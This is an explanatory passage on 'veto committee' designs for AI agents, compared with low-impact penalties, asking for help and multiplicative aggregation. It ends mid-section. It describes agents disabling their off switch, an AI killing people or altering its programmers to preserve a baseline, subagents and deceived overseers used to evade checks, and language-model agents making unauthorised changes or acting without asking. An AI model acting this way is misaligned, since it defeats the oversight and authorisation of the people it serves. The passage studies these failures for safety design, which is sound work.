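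Players were more likely to reject an offer when the vote had to be unanimous, so groups under that rule lost more money to delay than groups under majority rule. They also divided the money more equally, and every player received something. Standard game theory predicts that the first proposal passes under either rule. It says the proposer should offer 30 percent to one other player under majority rule and keep 70, but offer 30 percent to each of the others under unanimity and keep 40.

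A strict veto committee would not have had this problem, because its members would have compared each offer only with the status quo. Players got nothing if they disagreed, so such members would have accepted any positive share. People rejected such offers because holding out might bring a better one, and separate AI models that expected further rounds might do the same. In a theoretical model of such bargaining in *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025), players also delay agreement under unanimity by asking for more, because they benefit from seeming hard to satisfy.

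*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a later experiment in which proposals failed more often in larger groups under both unanimity and majority rule. Unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups.

Unanimity is not always less efficient than majority rule. If the sum to be divided may grow, a majority can settle too early, while players who all have a veto can wait for it to grow. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) found support for this prediction in the laboratory. But in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* (Glassmann and Sauermann, 2012), where groups decided on contributions to a shared good, majority rule could leave the groups better off than unanimity.

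James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a stricter voting rule protects each person from decisions that harm them but makes agreement harder to reach. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), groups chose their own rule and tended towards less strict ones when deciding was costly and bad decisions did little harm. By the same logic, a veto for every member is better suited to an agent whose mistakes would do serious harm than to one that runs routine errands.

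The best-known case of paralysis by veto is the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Under its liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. In the three-decade reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use the veto. The constitution of 1791 abolished it.

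Two features made the Polish veto especially damaging. First, an objection to one bill destroyed all the others. An AI designer can avoid this by having the committee vote on unrelated changes separately. Second, an outsider who wanted to paralyse the state had to win over only one deputy. This weakness is harder to avoid. One hostile member can stop a veto committee, just as one can stop Kalai and colleagues' group of models.

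### What an agent can do at a deadlock

The simplest response is to leave things as they are, as the voting rule already requires. That may cause harm, as with the leaking tank, and an agent that does it too often is useless. Researchers have examined this risk in agents trained in small simulated worlds. Sometimes leaving things as they are is impossible. A self-driving car at full speed keeps moving down the road even if it holds the wheel still.

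Such an agent needs a default policy to follow whenever the members cannot agree. For the car, this might be to slow down and stop at the side of the road. The agent carries out its default without a vote, so the members cannot veto the default even if it would cause harm. A designer should therefore keep the default simple enough to test thoroughly, and may need different defaults for different situations.

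The agent can also ask a person for guidance. Smith and colleagues accept that an agent with enough objectives and sufficiently cautious settings might never act, but they suggest that this "might be a feature rather than a bug", because paralysis can show when to ask for human feedback. A deadlocked agent can ask a more useful question than one that is merely unsure, because it can report which committee members object to a plan and how much each would lose. The person can then decide whether the gains are worth those losses.

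After a veto, the agent should first search for changes that every member accepts, and ask a person only if none of them would get the task done. If it asked after every veto, and ten independent members each vetoed half of all proposals at random, a person would have to deal with 1,023 of every 1,024. Some harmful plans will not cause deadlock, because if all the members make the same mistake, they approve the plan and the agent asks no one. And if a person's answer can overrule a veto, the members protect only what that person is unwilling to give up, so an agent can get around them by misleading the person.

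### What asking costs

Research on agents that learn from a mentor gives some idea of how often an agent would have to ask for help. In these models, the agent faces a series of situations and in each one either acts on its own or asks the mentor what to do. Trial and error is dangerous because some mistakes are irreversible.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success by the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding one in round t, given that none has happened before, the overall chance over T rounds is

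μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Small risks compound quickly over many rounds. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each round has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections.

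The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that standard methods can learn and if advice carries over between similar situations. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give a procedure in which the agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and normally follows it. The agent asks the mentor again if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it would now take. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero.

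Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions cannot be undone. If k numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over T steps grows no faster than about

T^((2k+1)/(2k+2)).

Leaving out constant factors, an agent that describes each situation with one number would ask for help in at most about 3 percent of a million steps. With ten numbers, the limit rises to 53 percent, and it would take 10²² steps to bring it down to 10 percent. These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask less often, but Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" with many dimensions. They expect that giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start would help considerably. Extra dimensions give a committee more ways to satisfy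 all its members, but they also make it harder for an agent to recognise a situation it has already asked about.

The guarantee does not directly apply to a veto committee, because the agent in these models asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, while a committee asks when its members disagree. Members can agree in a situation unlike any they have seen, and they can also deadlock over a trade-off that a person has already settled many times. A designer could have the agent ask when either condition holds and reuse earlier answers in similar cases. The agent would still need a reliable way to measure similarity, which the theory assumes it has, and its safety would still depend on the mentor's.

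Tests on language models suggest that stopping when a task is risky or unclear can improve safety with little loss of helpfulness. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or controlling a smart lock, in which the instructions left out something important. When the models had to quit and explain why if they could not rule out harm or needed more information, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling the models only that they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17.

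Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58 percent and became safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. One small Llama model never quit. Average helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 before the models could quit, so it had little room to fall, and Bonagiri and colleagues think the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. An agent that quit as often on clear, routine tasks would lose much more helpfulness. Each task ended when the model quit, so the experiment did not count the time a person would have spent answering.

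## Is a veto committee a low-impact agent?

A low-impact agent is usually one whose designer penalises or constrains it for changing the world more than its task needs. A veto committee that rejects most proposals also changes little, but it rejects them because a member objects, whatever the size of the change. It can therefore approve an enormous change unanimously, and it would veto some small losses that a low-impact agent will often accept.

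### What low impact is for

Some harmless-sounding goals become dangerous when a very powerful AI pursues them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that such an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy a woman's cancer by killing her. A designer can add a condition to rule out each bad outcome, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose one general condition, that the AI should do its task and otherwise leave the world much as it would have been without the AI. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this the "do nothing else" part of the problem.

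Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's goal as

U = u − μR.

Here u scores success at the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The score u has an upper limit but R does not, so success at the task can't outweigh an unlimited impact.

To measure R, they suggest describing the world with millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then estimates how much switching it on changes the probabilities of their values. The designer need not care about any of these quantities, which are included because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. By contrast, the members of a veto committee stand for particular things the designer wants to protect.

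### Choosing the baseline

Impact is a difference, so the designer has to decide what to compare the world with. A veto committee needs such a baseline too, because a member can only lose relative to something. Researchers have mainly considered three:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever switched the AI on.
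- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything it has done so far.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the three baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a change from the starting state, and agents with the starting-state baseline usually took the dish off the belt to stop the diner from eating it. The paper calls this interference.

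A veto committee with the same baseline would have a further problem. Once the diner had eaten, every option would leave a member that valued the dish below its baseline, so that member would veto them all, including doing nothing. A penalty, by contrast, can still rank options that all fall short of the baseline.

In another world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a change from the inaction baseline. Many agents with that baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting. A committee has no incentive to do this, since no member loses anything when the vase is rescued. But its vase member would not object if the vase broke later, because it is broken in the baseline anyway.

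The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset and guarantees a committee at least one permitted option, because the baseline is itself doing nothing, so doing nothing is never worse than it. However, it handles delayed harm poorly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, a moment later the vase will break unless the agent acts, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. Designers deal with this by simulating what would follow each action if the agent then did nothing more.

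This repair has a gap. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an agent that has to leave a house to go shopping. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so it predicts a broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty for opening the door. Once outside, the agent receives no further penalty for leaving the door open, so it has no reason to close it.

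If the committee voted on one step at a time, the agent could never leave the house, because the member that protects the vase would veto opening the door. The committee would have to vote on the whole plan of opening the door, leaving and closing it. It would also need a rule that the agent can't drop the rest of an approved plan without another vote. Otherwise the agent could leave the door open, and the vase would break.

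The example also limits the earlier result that a series of trades every member accepts can never lower a member's score. That result holds only if the committee causes every change. If the world also changes on its own and the baseline changes with it, members can lose a great deal without any proposal counting as a loss they could veto.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. A car driven by a veto committee might be approaching a bend with a cyclist just beyond it. One committee member scores the passengers' safety out of 100, and another scores the cyclist's.

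| Action | Passengers | Cyclist | Vote if the baseline is holding the wheel still | Vote if the baseline is braking and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the wheel still | 5 | 100 | passes | vetoed |
| Brake and stop | 97 | 98 | vetoed | passes |
| Steer round the bend | 99 | 99 | vetoed | passes |
| Swerve into a ditch | 40 | 100 | passes | vetoed |

If the baseline is to hold the wheel still, the cyclist's member vetoes both sensible actions because each is slightly riskier for the cyclist than a crash into the barrier. The committee allows the ditch because it is better for the passengers than the barrier. If the baseline is instead to brake and stop, every vote reverses, even though the scores stay the same.

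A penalty goes wrong in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that such baselines are hard to define without knowing the task.

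Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use it to separate the outcomes an agent causes from those it doesn't, so they treat it as what happens by default, even if that is bad. Lindner and colleagues' view suits a veto committee better, because the agent usually carries out the baseline after a veto.

### Two measures of impact

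Once there is a baseline, the designer needs a measure of distance from it. Older methods checked only whether the agent could still get back to where it started, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the size of the damage into account. It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world. Let s be the current state, s′ the baseline state, and N the number of possible states. R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and it is lower the more steps the agent needs. The penalty is

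d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over every state x. The "max" means that only reductions count.

In the simplest version, R is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach and 0 for any it can't. If a room contains two vases, each intact in half of the possible states, breaking one puts half of the states out of reach and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both raises the penalty to 0.75.

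Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and measure how well it could pursue each of them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that goal. Rewards further in the future count for less. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

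Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent divides this by the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that the units don't matter. It then multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts the product from its task reward. The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, each with a tempting side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it gets permanently stuck. They normally used 30 auxiliary goals with randomly chosen rewards. The version that planned ahead got the best result in all five worlds, though nobody had told it what counted as a side effect.

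### Turning the penalty into a veto

It takes only a small change to turn attainable utility preservation into a veto committee. Each auxiliary goal becomes a member, and the agent may take action a in state s only if

Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every member i.

A committee might have three members whose attainable values are all 10 if the agent does nothing. One action would raise all three values to 50, and another would lower one of them to 9. Either action would complete a task worth 1, and λ is 0.67, as in most of Turner and colleagues' experiments.

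| | All three values rise to 50 | One value falls to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 120 | 1 |
| Total change divided by 30 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Task reward minus penalty | −1.68 | 0.98 |
| Agent with the penalty | refuses | accepts |
| Veto committee | approves | blocks |

The two agents make opposite choices. The first action might be taking control of a large bank account, which would help with almost any goal, and the second might be using up a sheet of paper. This kind of committee will tend to approve whatever makes the agent more powerful, because its members score what the agent could do for them. The pizza committee's members scored what they already had, so a bank account would have made no difference to them.

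The designs differ in whether gains count as impact and in whether a benefit elsewhere can make up for a loss.

| | A large enough benefit can outweigh it | Nothing can outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Only losses count | Relative reachability | Veto committee |
| Gains and losses both count | Attainable utility preservation | A ban on all change |

If a designer keeps raising the weight on a penalty that counts only losses, the agent eventually behaves like a veto committee. A penalty that also counts gains doesn't produce this behavior at any weight. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals comes close to a ban on all change. It sets the penalty, R, to the largest difference that the AI's existence makes, in either direction, to any of a large set of utility functions. One strongly affected function is enough to make the penalty large, much as one member can veto a plan, but this is true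 even if the function gains.

Writers on agents with several objectives use "low impact" in two senses. In the first, the agent tries to minimise every measured impact, whether good, bad or neutral. In the second, it strongly avoids large losses on any of its objectives, for example by scoring outcomes with functions that penalise larger losses disproportionately. A veto committee is low-impact only in the second sense.

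### Why a low-impact agent counts gains

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for improvements, which they admit looks confusing at first, because a penalty that counts only losses would not deter it from disabling its off switch. If an agent expects people to switch it off unless it acts, every auxiliary goal has an attainable value of zero under inaction. Disabling the switch raises all these values, so a losses-only penalty is zero. In the grid world that tested this, relative reachability and a losses-only version of attainable utility preservation both disabled the switch, but the full version did not.

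A veto committee with these members would also vote unanimously to disable the switch, because doing so is a Pareto improvement. Only a member that protects the switch would prevent this.

The same committee might refuse to finish its job. In several of these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so every member would vote against finishing. A strict veto is like an unlimited λ. The penalised agent still gained 0.33 by finishing when λ was 0.67, but Turner and colleagues found that it never finished when λ was above 1.

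Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict rule for much the same reason. A rule against irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much anyone wanted the omelette. A penalty can be set high enough that the agent walks around a vase instead of breaking it, but low enough that it still breaks the eggs.

Counting gains as impact can also deter an AI from doing good. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. An impact penalty would discourage it from capturing the gas, while a veto committee would approve if no member objected.

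### Interests without a member

A factory committee with members for output, cost and worker safety will approve dumping waste in a river if this is cheap and the workers don't drink the water, because no member represents the river. A broad measure of impact would count the change to the river even if the designer had never thought about the river.

The main attraction of low impact is that it doesn't depend on knowing the designer's true goal. According to Turner and colleagues, spilled paint or a broken machine gets in the way of many different goals, so even a random selection will probably include some of the goals it affects. In their small worlds, five random goals were enough, even though the designer's true goal might not have been among them.

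A committee could use randomly chosen goals in the same way, but the agent would hardly be able to move. When it steps to the left, everything on its right becomes one step further away. Any goal that rewards being on the right can then be achieved slightly less well, because later rewards count for less. The penalty for such a small loss would be tiny, but a committee member with that goal would veto the step. The designer could count only permanent losses, which would let the agent walk around but bring back the problem with the omelette.

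The alternative is to choose the members by hand and add one for each neglected interest, such as the river. But a new member adds protection only by vetoing changes that the others would have approved, so any protection it adds also makes deadlock more likely. The designer has to weigh this against the harm to interests that no member represents. Deadlock is at least easy to notice, but the designer may not realize that a member is missing until the harm is done.

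A general measure of impact still depends partly on a choice of what to protect. In Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, an AI penalized for the total mass of waste will prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help, since a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one lets it run with the toxic reaction. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Low impact* likewise calls the question of which features of the world must stay undisturbed "value-laden". In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

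A designer could combine the two methods by using the impact measure as an alarm. Arbital suggests that a reliable measure could pick out which parts of a plan to show to the operators, and Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask for feedback. With such an alarm, the agent would ask a person before carrying out a plan with a very large impact, even if every committee member approved it. The members would still block smaller changes that harmed something they protect.

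### Known failures of impact penalties

An agent that tries to keep everything the same may do strange things to keep it that way. In an example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then kills people to keep the death rate at its former level. Such an AI might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. A veto committee has no such reason to undo its successes, since no member loses when fewer people die.

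However, a veto committee does give the agent a reason to compensate for losses, though the compensation is only as good as the members' scores. If a member's score counts trees, the agent can get that member to approve felling an old forest by planting a sapling for every tree it cuts down.

Chaotic systems cause trouble for both designs. Almost any action eventually changes the weather, so a crude measure may give every action the maximum impact, in which case the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice. Other measures make the agent avoid acting at all, and Lindner and colleagues expect this to get worse as agents become better at predicting the details.

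The same would happen to a committee. A member that cares about the harvest in one region would not object to a car journey whose effect on next year's rain is unpredictable. But if the agent could predict that effect, the member would veto about half of all journeys, assuming they were as likely to reduce the harvest as to increase it.

Penalties also need the right weight. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against starting with a very high μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The AI might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next, because the range of μ that makes it both useful and safe may be narrow or may not exist. A strict veto has the advantage of having no weight to adjust. The designer loses some of this advantage by letting members ignore small losses to avoid deadlock, because somebody then has to decide which losses count as small.

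Armstrong and Levinstein note that many low-impact AIs might together have a large impact even though none does so alone. Veto committees that act one after another are safer in this respect, because if each change leaves a member no worse off, a hundred changes in a row also leave it no worse off. Committees that act at the same time lose this advantage. For example, ten committees could each approve drawing water from a lake that can spare enough for only one.

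A veto committee can miss a harm that would also occur in the baseline, where the committee does nothing. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each of which will take over if the other fails. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would produce the same result, so each judges its own impact to be close to zero. Two veto committees would make the same mistake. If the task harmed a member of either committee, that member would see the same loss whether or not its own committee acted, so it would have no grounds for a veto. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues more generally that an agent can undermine penalties such as attainable utility preservation by creating other agents (subagents) to act for it.

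### Recent designs and tests

Recent designs use low impact as one safeguard among several. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything. Because it ranks above the task, no amount of success at the task can justify a higher impact. The off switch is covered by a separate objective that ranks higher still. A strict order also avoids deadlock, because the higher objective takes precedence when two conflict. The lower one then has no veto, so the designer must be sure of the order.

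In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead add up the concerns of several overseers of a language-model agent. The agent gives up a useful action only when the total is large enough.

Unwanted side effects are common in language-model agents that do office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any others, apart from routine bookkeeping, as side effects. The models caused side effects in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. About half of the runs with side effects affected somebody outside the workplace, for example through an email to a customer.

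The models varied much more in side effects than in success. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 86 percent of its goals and made unauthorised changes in 5.5 percent of its runs, while Qwen 3.5 Plus achieved 91 percent of its goals and made unauthorised changes in 25.9 percent of its runs. Side effects were about twice as common when the task involved linked records, such as a series of meetings or a customer's email with a related internal ticket.

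This test applies the "do nothing else" standard almost literally. If the user asks for a reply to a customer and the model also comments on the internal ticket, the comment counts as a side effect even if it helps everyone. A veto committee would allow the comment unless it made some member worse off. The strict standard is easier to check because it requires only a list of permitted changes, not a judgement about who gains or loses. Three annotators reviewed a sample of changes, and their majority verdict matched the test's result in 72 of the 78 cases where they reached a majority.

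The models did worst when a request was ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two with that subject. The models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of such cases, although they were instructed to ask.

A veto might not have stopped them. If forwarding the right email is worth 1 to the user, forwarding the wrong one is worth −0.5, and doing nothing is worth 0, then a guess between the two emails is worth 0.25 on average, and a member that represents the user would allow it. Asking the user would be better, but the veto only compares the guess with doing nothing, so the committee would have to prefer asking when it chooses among the permitted options.

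In a further test on 115 of the tasks, the researchers told three models to get confirmation before making changes. Unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 percent, but the share of goals achieved also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. This is a much clearer loss than in the experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues, where models that could quit risky tasks became only slightly less helpful on average.

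Other safeguards act on single steps. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system called POLAR that blocks an agent from using a tool when the effect would be hard to reverse. This amounts to a committee with one protective member, which objects only to actions that are hard to reverse. The same paper reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

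Habits that suit a harmless task can also carry over to a riskier one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), language-model agents first completed a harmless task, such as cleaning up files, that encouraged a particular way of working. They then began a new session with a memory of that task and a different assignment, such as changing a payment. The paper found that such memories can lead an agent to take an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

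## Does multiplying objectives work as a softer veto?

A strict veto blocks any change that lowers any member's score by even a hundredth of a point. A designer who finds this too rigid can use a soft veto, which lets a member's severe loss outweigh large gains to others without forbidding every loss. Some trained systems do this with penalties that grow exponentially with the loss, or by combining several models that each score the system's output. The simplest version multiplies the members' scores instead of adding them.

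### The product rule

Suppose no member's score is ever negative. The agent rates option x by the weighted product

S(x) = u₁(x)^w₁ × u₂(x)^w₂ × … × uₙ(x)^wₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive, add up to 1 and set how much each member counts. If all the weights are equal, S is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the plain product. Scores of 4 and 9, for example, have a geometric mean of 6 and an ordinary average of 6.5. Taking the root doesn't change which option comes first, so with equal weights the agent can simply compare products.

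If any member scores zero, the product S is zero. A member's influence also grows as its score approaches zero, because changing member i's score uᵢ by a small amount δ changes the logarithm of S by about wᵢδ/uᵢ. With equal weights, raising one member's score from 0.1 to 0.11 increases S as much as raising another's from 10 to 11.

Multiplying objectives makes the agent, in effect, compare percentage changes. Suppose two members both start at 5, so their product is 25. If one falls to 4, the agent accepts the change as long as the other rises above 6.25. If one falls to 1, the other has to rise above 25, and if one falls to 0.1, above 250. If one falls to zero, the product is zero however much the other gains.

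### Four rules, four options

The table compares the product with a sum, a minimum and a strict veto. The minimum rates each option by its lowest score.

| Option | Scores | Sum | Minimum | Product | Strict veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 25 | default |
| A | (4, 20) | 24 | 4 | 80 | blocked |
| B | (6, 6) | 12 | 6 | 36 | permitted |
| C | (0.1, 100) | 100.1 | 0.1 | 10 | blocked |

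An agent that maximises the sum of the members' scores picks C, which reduces the first member's score to almost nothing. One that maximises the product picks A, which cuts the first member's score by a fifth and quadruples the second's. One that maximises the minimum picks B, the only change that the strict veto permits. Maximising the product therefore works as a soft veto should, because it blocks ruinous losses but allows ordinary ones.

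The minimum and the strict veto agree here, but they are different rules. If the status quo were (5, 20), an agent that maximises the minimum would still move to (6, 6), but a strict veto would block that move because the second member would lose 14 points.

The product blocks C only because the second member's gain is too small. If C gave that member more than 800, the agent would choose it over A. A designer can prevent this by capping the scores. With a cap of 100, an agent that starts at (5, 5) will never accept a change that takes a member below 0.25.

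This protection gets weaker as the committee grows. Suppose ten members each score 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If a plan raises nine of them to 100, the tenth can fall to about 0.1 before the product drops below its starting value. The designer can give more weight to a member that protects something vital. If the tenth member has half of the total weight, its score can fall only to 25 in this example.

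Losses can also build up over time. A strict veto would block a change that cuts one member's score by 20 percent and raises another's by 30 percent, but an agent that multiplies the scores accepts it because the product rises by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). After ten such changes, the first member has only 11 percent of its original score.

Multiplying also removes the committee's bias toward the status quo, because the product ranks every pair of options. For the pizza committee, plain cheese, pepperoni and mushroom pizzas all have a product of 0, since each gives at least one member a score of 0. The agent is indifferent between them, so it will swap pepperoni for mushroom, which the pepperoni member would have vetoed. When one member's score is 0, the product doesn't protect the others either, because (0, 100) and (0, 1) count as equally good.

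### Where to put zero

*Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) points out that a designer who multiplies utilities can rescale them without changing the ranking, but adding a constant can change it. If we multiply all of one member's scores by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the ranking stays the same. The designer therefore doesn't need to put the members on a common scale, which is also an advantage of the strict veto.

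Adding a constant, however, can change the agent's choice. If we add one point to every score in the table, the products become 36 for the status quo, 105 for A, 49 for B and 111.1 for C, so the agent now picks C. The members' preferences haven't changed, because adding a constant to a utility function never changes how it ranks the options, even when outcomes are uncertain.

The designer therefore has to choose a zero point for each member, the outcome it scores as zero. This amounts to deciding what counts as ruin. Even for a quantity with a seemingly obvious zero, such as the number of fish in a lake, the choice depends on what the member counts. If a member counts only the 1,000 fish in one lake, a plan that kills them all lowers its score to zero. If it counts a million fish in lakes across the country, the same plan lowers its score by 0.1 percent, which a small gain elsewhere can outweigh.

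The essay *should we maximize the geometric expectation* discusses this dependence on things the decision doesn't affect. An agent that multiplies scores might have to find out whether there is life in distant galaxies before making a choice that affects only people on Earth. An agent that adds scores wouldn't, because distant life would add the same constant to every option.

Zeros cause further trouble if the agent also multiplies across possible outcomes. The geometric expectation of a gamble is

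G = u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × … × uₘ^pₘ,

where the gamble gives utility uⱼ with probability pⱼ. If any outcome with a positive probability has a utility of zero, so does the whole gamble. The essay imagines that only 1,000 people are left on Earth. One option gives a 51 percent chance that they all survive and a 49 percent chance that they all die. The other saves 500 of them, chosen at random. The geometric expectation of lives saved is 0 for the first option and 500 for the second, although each person has a slightly better chance of surviving under the first.

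This rule would leave a cautious forecaster unable to choose. Almost any plan, and even doing nothing, has some tiny chance of killing all the fish in a lake, so every option scores zero. The essay's remedy is to choose the option with the lowest probability of a zero and use the other outcomes only to break ties. But an agent that does this will give up any benefit, however large, to reduce that probability even slightly.

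### Multiplying gains over the status quo

The best-known choice of zero point comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem*, published in 1950. The mathematician John Nash asked what two people should agree on if both can gain from cooperating. Let d₁ and d₂ be the utilities they get if they fail to agree. His solution is to choose the option that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

among those that leave neither person below d₁ or d₂. Adding a constant to one person's utilities now makes no difference, because the subtraction removes it.

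If a committee uses the status quo, (5, 5), as its disagreement point, this rule restores the strict veto. Option A changes the members' scores by −1 and +15, and option C changes them by −4.9 and +95. The rule excludes both because each lowers one member's score. Option B raises both scores by 1 and is the only change left.

Nash's product also helps the committee choose between permitted changes. In an earlier example, the status quo scored (1, 1), and the committee could move to (1, 9) or (5, 4). When the scores were added, the choice depended on the units of the first member's scale. Multiplying the members' gains over the status quo gives 0 × 8 = 0 for (1, 9) and 4 × 3 = 12 for (5, 4). If the first member's scores are all multiplied by ten, these products become 0 and 120, so the committee still chooses (5, 4).

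A designer can also put the zero somewhere below the status quo. Suppose it is k points below for both members, and write g₁ and g₂ for their gains or losses. The product is then

(k + g₁)(k + g₂) = k² + k(g₁ + g₂) + g₁g₂.

When k is 0, only the product of the gains remains. When k is very large, the middle term dominates the comparison, and the agent ranks options almost exactly by the sum of their gains. If the agent first removes any option that takes a member below zero, then in the table of four options it picks B when k is below about 1.3, A when k is between 1.3 and 5.9, and C when k is higher. The original table used a k of 5. How soft the veto is therefore depends on a number the designer has to choose, much like the weight on an impact penalty.

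Setting the zero at the status quo is in one way too strict. If a change helps one member and leaves another unaffected, the product of their gains is zero, the same as for doing nothing. *Geometric UDT*, in discussing AI systems that have to learn what people value, points out that two members with exactly opposite goals make this problem a lasting one. Suppose one member of a greenhouse committee wants more warmth, another wants less, and a third wants more light. Adding light would help the third member without affecting the others, so the voting rule would permit it. But the two opposed members gain nothing from more light, and any change in temperature would make one of them worse off, so the product of gains can never rise above zero.

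The essay uses Nash's rule to stop an AI from ignoring what it learns. Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows, and the AI thinks both equally likely. It can make one or the other, and it will soon find out which people value. Puppies are worth 90 if people value them, and rainbows are worth 100 if people value those. Under either hypothesis, what the AI would have made under the other counts as much as what it actually makes. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, while making whatever people turn out to value has an expected value of 95. An AI that commits in advance to the policy with the higher expected value will make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

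*Geometric UDT* instead treats the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree, is making whatever people turn out to value. Always making rainbows would lower the puppy hypothesis's score from 90 to 0, so the bargain excludes that policy.

### When two losses make a gain

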